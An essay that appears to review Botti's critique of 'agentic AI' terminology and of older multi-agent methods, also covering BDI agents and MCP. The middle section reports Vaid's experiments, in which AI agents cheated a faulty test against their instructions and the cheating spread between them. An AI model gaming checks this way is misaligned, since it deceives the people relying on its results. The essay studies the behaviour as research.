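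Suppose the thermostat in IBM's house worked this way. At noon it has stored that the owner will be home at six and that electricity is cheapest between two and four. It could heat the house all afternoon, at five, or during the cheap hours, and it commits to the cheap hours. A slight drop in the outdoor temperature at one does not make it reconsider. If the power fails at two and the supplier expects to restore it at five, the thermostat can no longer heat the house during the cheap hours, so it drops that intention and chooses again.

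Botti sees three harms in the new vocabulary:

- Newcomers may overlook decades of research on how to design and evaluate agents, and so repeat old mistakes.
- The terms are confusing. "Agentic AI agents" means agents that are like agents, and "multiagentic" makes an adjective out of "multi-agent", which already is one.
- Readers may think that today's AI laboratories invented abilities that researchers described in the 1990s, which inflates expectations and misplaces credit.

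The first would do the most harm, but Botti gives little evidence that it has happened. His closest example is that some early groups of language-model agents got stuck in loops of asking each other questions. He thinks game theory or research on coordination could explain many such surprises.

### The methods he wants to keep

Botti's first practical request is a proper language for agents to use with each other. An American research programme that began in about 1990 concluded that agents need to share a way of writing knowledge down, a vocabulary with agreed meanings, and a language that marks each message's purpose, such as asking or informing. Language-model agents mostly give each other instructions in ordinary prose. Botti considers this fine for a prototype, but expects misunderstandings and wordiness to become a problem as systems grow.

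*Agentifying Agentic AI*, by Umeå University agent researchers Dignum and Dignum (2025), gives an example of how a request between agents can go wrong. Someone who wants to avoid a visitor has a software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer if it already has the arrival time, but it should not write to the visitor to find out, revealing who asked. The older agent communication languages have separate message types for these two requests, whereas a language model has to infer from the wording which one the sender meant.

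Botti also wants developers to reuse coordination methods. He imagines a virtual sales team in which one agent finds customers, another writes emails and a third schedules calls. Dividing this work is an allocation and scheduling problem, so the team's designers could use existing algorithms instead of trial and error. For open systems, where agents from different developers come and go, he recommends agreement technologies.

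He welcomed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a move towards common standards, but gave its date as 2023. The AI company Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024, according to its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The correct date slightly helps his argument, because he places the boom in language-model agents in 2023 and, as Anthropic acknowledged, developers had to write a separate connection for every new data source until MCP appeared. His comparison of MCP with the older standards is less exact, because those were languages that governed messages between agents, while MCP connects an AI system to data and tools.

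Botti says the excitement about the new systems is justified, because a hand-coded BDI agent has only a fixed library of plans, while a language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write the code or text for each. He also says that agent researchers must update their tools. Classical agents were poor at acquiring knowledge and learning from experience, and he suggests giving a BDI agent a language model as its planner.

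Botti was more doubtful about how much the new agents could do alone, and wrote that complex tasks still required considerable human intervention. That judgement soon became outdated. By November 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) described agents that act with little human direction as ubiquitous in modern work.

### The 2026 version

Botti expanded the paper into a Spanish-language chapter for *Ingeniería de la IA responsable* (2026). The book, from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, grew out of a day of talks in October 2025. In 2025 Botti had called the current use of "agentic" incorrect, but in *Agentic AI y Multiagentic* (Botti, 2026) he wrote that the term "no es incorrecto" (is not incorrect) if it means a stage at which developers combine generative models with structured knowledge and existing agent theory. He still rejected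 "multiagentic" as unscientific.

The change is smaller than it looks. He says companies use the term for any system that decides and acts towards a high-level goal, so his condition excludes much of its use. The chapter also ends by repeating the old advice to call these systems by their established names.

Botti now describes agentic AI as a possible modern form of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. In his comparison, the beliefs are the model's numerical representations of its context, the desires are prompts, and the intentions are the sequences of actions it generates. The comparison is weak because in a true BDI agent, as Botti explains elsewhere in the chapter, all three are explicit data structures, and the agent has conditions for dropping an intention. A prompt and a generated list of steps don't include such conditions. Dignum and Dignum list BDI among the things current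 systems lack, for much the same reason. Today's systems fit the general definition of an agent that Botti defends, but most are not BDI agents.

### The case for a new term

Botti's definition of an agent is broad enough to include a thermostat, an example he uses himself. Putting a thermostat in the same class as a program that writes software may be correct, but it is of little use to a buyer, an engineer or a regulator. Before language models, somebody usually had to write an agent's plans in advance, so it could do only what its designer had foreseen. A general-purpose model largely removes that limit. People without programming skills can now set an agent to work, but failures are harder to predict because nobody can list the agent's plans and check them beforehand. A new term could be useful for marking a change this large, even if the definition of an agent stayed the same.

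Botti concedes much of this in his remark about fixed libraries of plans. In the 2026 chapter he responds by distinguishing between the concept of an agent, its internal architecture and the technology that runs it, and he argues that language models mainly change the technology. This is a good reply to the claim that agency itself is new, but a large enough change in technology can deserve its own name. The better objection is that there is a more exact name, "LLM-based agents" (LLM stands for large language model), which Botti himself uses. It identifies what has changed and keeps the connection with earlier research.

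The term "agentic AI" is less exact, even among people who favour it. Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agentic AI*, a review of 94 articles, define it first as an autonomous entity and then as an ecosystem of agents under a central orchestrator. They present it as a new stage after "AI agents", which in their view have limited awareness of context and handle narrow tasks. The table compares the five key aspects of agentic AI they list with ideas from the older research that Botti cites. Neither he nor the review makes this comparison.

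| Aspect in Haque and colleagues | Nearest older idea |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Goal-oriented behaviour | Proactivity |
| Perception and interaction | Reactivity |
| Multi-agent coordination | Social ability |
| Adaptability and learning | The "learning agent" in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook |

Every aspect has a close counterpart, which supports Botti on the definition. The review also offers some evidence of the first harm he describes. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that agentic AI uses ideas from multi-agent systems, but in their table of AI's history they date AI agents from the 2020s and include no entry for the agent research of the 1990s. Their main search covered only articles from 2021 to 2025, although they added 22 others on history and architecture.

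Dignum and Dignum agree with Botti that the older research is valuable, but they keep the new term. They say that "agentic" is a misnomer for a system that cannot deal properly with other agents, and they want developers to improve the systems until the word fits. Their method starts with a traditional agent and gives the language model limited jobs inside it, so that the agent can check each result. They warn that without this check, a model that cannot get an appointment with the right person may book one with somebody else who is free.

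They also admit that agent researchers have failed to communicate their own work. The new vocabulary is therefore only part of the reason newcomers may not know the older literature.

### Whether the older methods help

Researchers can test by experiment whether older methods improve today's agents, which is a separate issue from the argument over names. Neither Botti nor Dignum and Dignum report such experiments. They rely on general arguments and examples.

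Vaid, of Harvard Business School, provides some indirect evidence from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on "reward hacking", or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

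In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer caught and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still went on to cheat.

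Vaid did not test agreement technologies or any other method from Botti's list, and neither of them has drawn the inferences made here. The results support Botti's general point that a group of agents needs to be studied as a group, since the same models behaved very differently alone and in groups. They also suggest that the design of communication matters. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning from an honest teammate, compared with 18 of 84 when a teammate posted a warning in the team chat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent.

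Electronic institutions, an older technique, might do more. Dignum and Dignum describe them as systems in which roles, protocols and rules structure what agents can do. Such a system could keep each submission out of the shared record until a reviewer approved it, so other agents would rarely see a cheat. But this would not solve the whole problem. In another of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone with an empty record cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

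Other results count against relying on the older methods. Every agent had a written rule, the simplest kind of norm, forbidding the cheat, yet cheating still spread. That spread also seems to depend on the agents being language models, which readily adopt solutions they find in their context. A hand-coded agent with a fixed set of plans would not copy a trick from a teammate's file unless its designer had provided for that. The choice of model also mattered greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. Better training may therefore do more than better coordination to prevent cheating.

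These experiments were limited to programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. A direct test of Botti's claim would compare results on the same task with and without, for example, reputation scores or a formal message language.

### Safety and neurosymbolic AI

Botti says little about safety. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* he notes that an agent might become uncontrollable or cause unintended harm, and replies that researchers have long discussed such problems as bounded and adjustable autonomy. Adjustable autonomy means that an agent can be given more or less freedom to act without permission. For example, a purchasing agent might be free to spend 50 euros and lose that freedom after a mistake. Botti adds that frameworks exist for building constraints or ethical standards into an agent's decisions, and that developers can adapt them to language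 models. He names none of them and gives no evidence that they would work with language models.

More specifically, Botti proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He expects it to be the next step in AI and includes "responsible AI" among its components. In such a system, a language model might interpret a request while a symbolic planner chooses a sequence of actions that respects certain constraints. The safety advantage is that the planner can block a forbidden action whatever the language model proposes, but someone has to state the constraint precisely. A rule against spending more than 50 euros is easy to write, but one that recognises every way of cheating on a test is much harder.

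### Values, regulation and jobs

Value-aware AI refers to systems that represent human values, such as fairness or safety, and take them into account when making decisions. Two chapters of the Funcas book, neither by Botti, deal with it. According to Funcas' *Presentación* (2026), the editors' introduction, Holger Billhardt, Alberto Fernández, Andrés Holgado and Sascha Ossowski wrote about how autonomous agents can act in line with a society's values, and Carles Sierra wrote about how agents can weigh conflicting values when they negotiate. Ossowski and Sierra are long-standing collaborators of Botti, but their proposals are not evidence of his position.

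In the editors' view, Botti's chapter fits naturally with the engineering of values in AI. Botti refers to ethical norms and responsible AI but proposes no way of representing values in a machine. Whether he has published on the subject elsewhere is unconfirmed.

His views on regulation, jobs and catastrophic risk are also unconfirmed. There is no known interview with him on these subjects, although he may well have discussed them in the Spanish or Valencian media. In the 2025 paper, he comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk in the sentence about uncontrollable agents, but he does not estimate how likely that outcome is.

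In December 2026 Botti moderated a panel at the ValgrAI awards on whether anyone really knows how to evaluate AI. The speakers included César Ferri of VRAIN and the civil-law professor Javier Plaza. The topic is close to Vaid's recommendation that evaluators test models in groups as well as alone. *Premiados diez talentos que están construyendo el futuro de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), an account from the Valencian university network Ruvid, names Botti as moderator but reports no opinion from him on the question.
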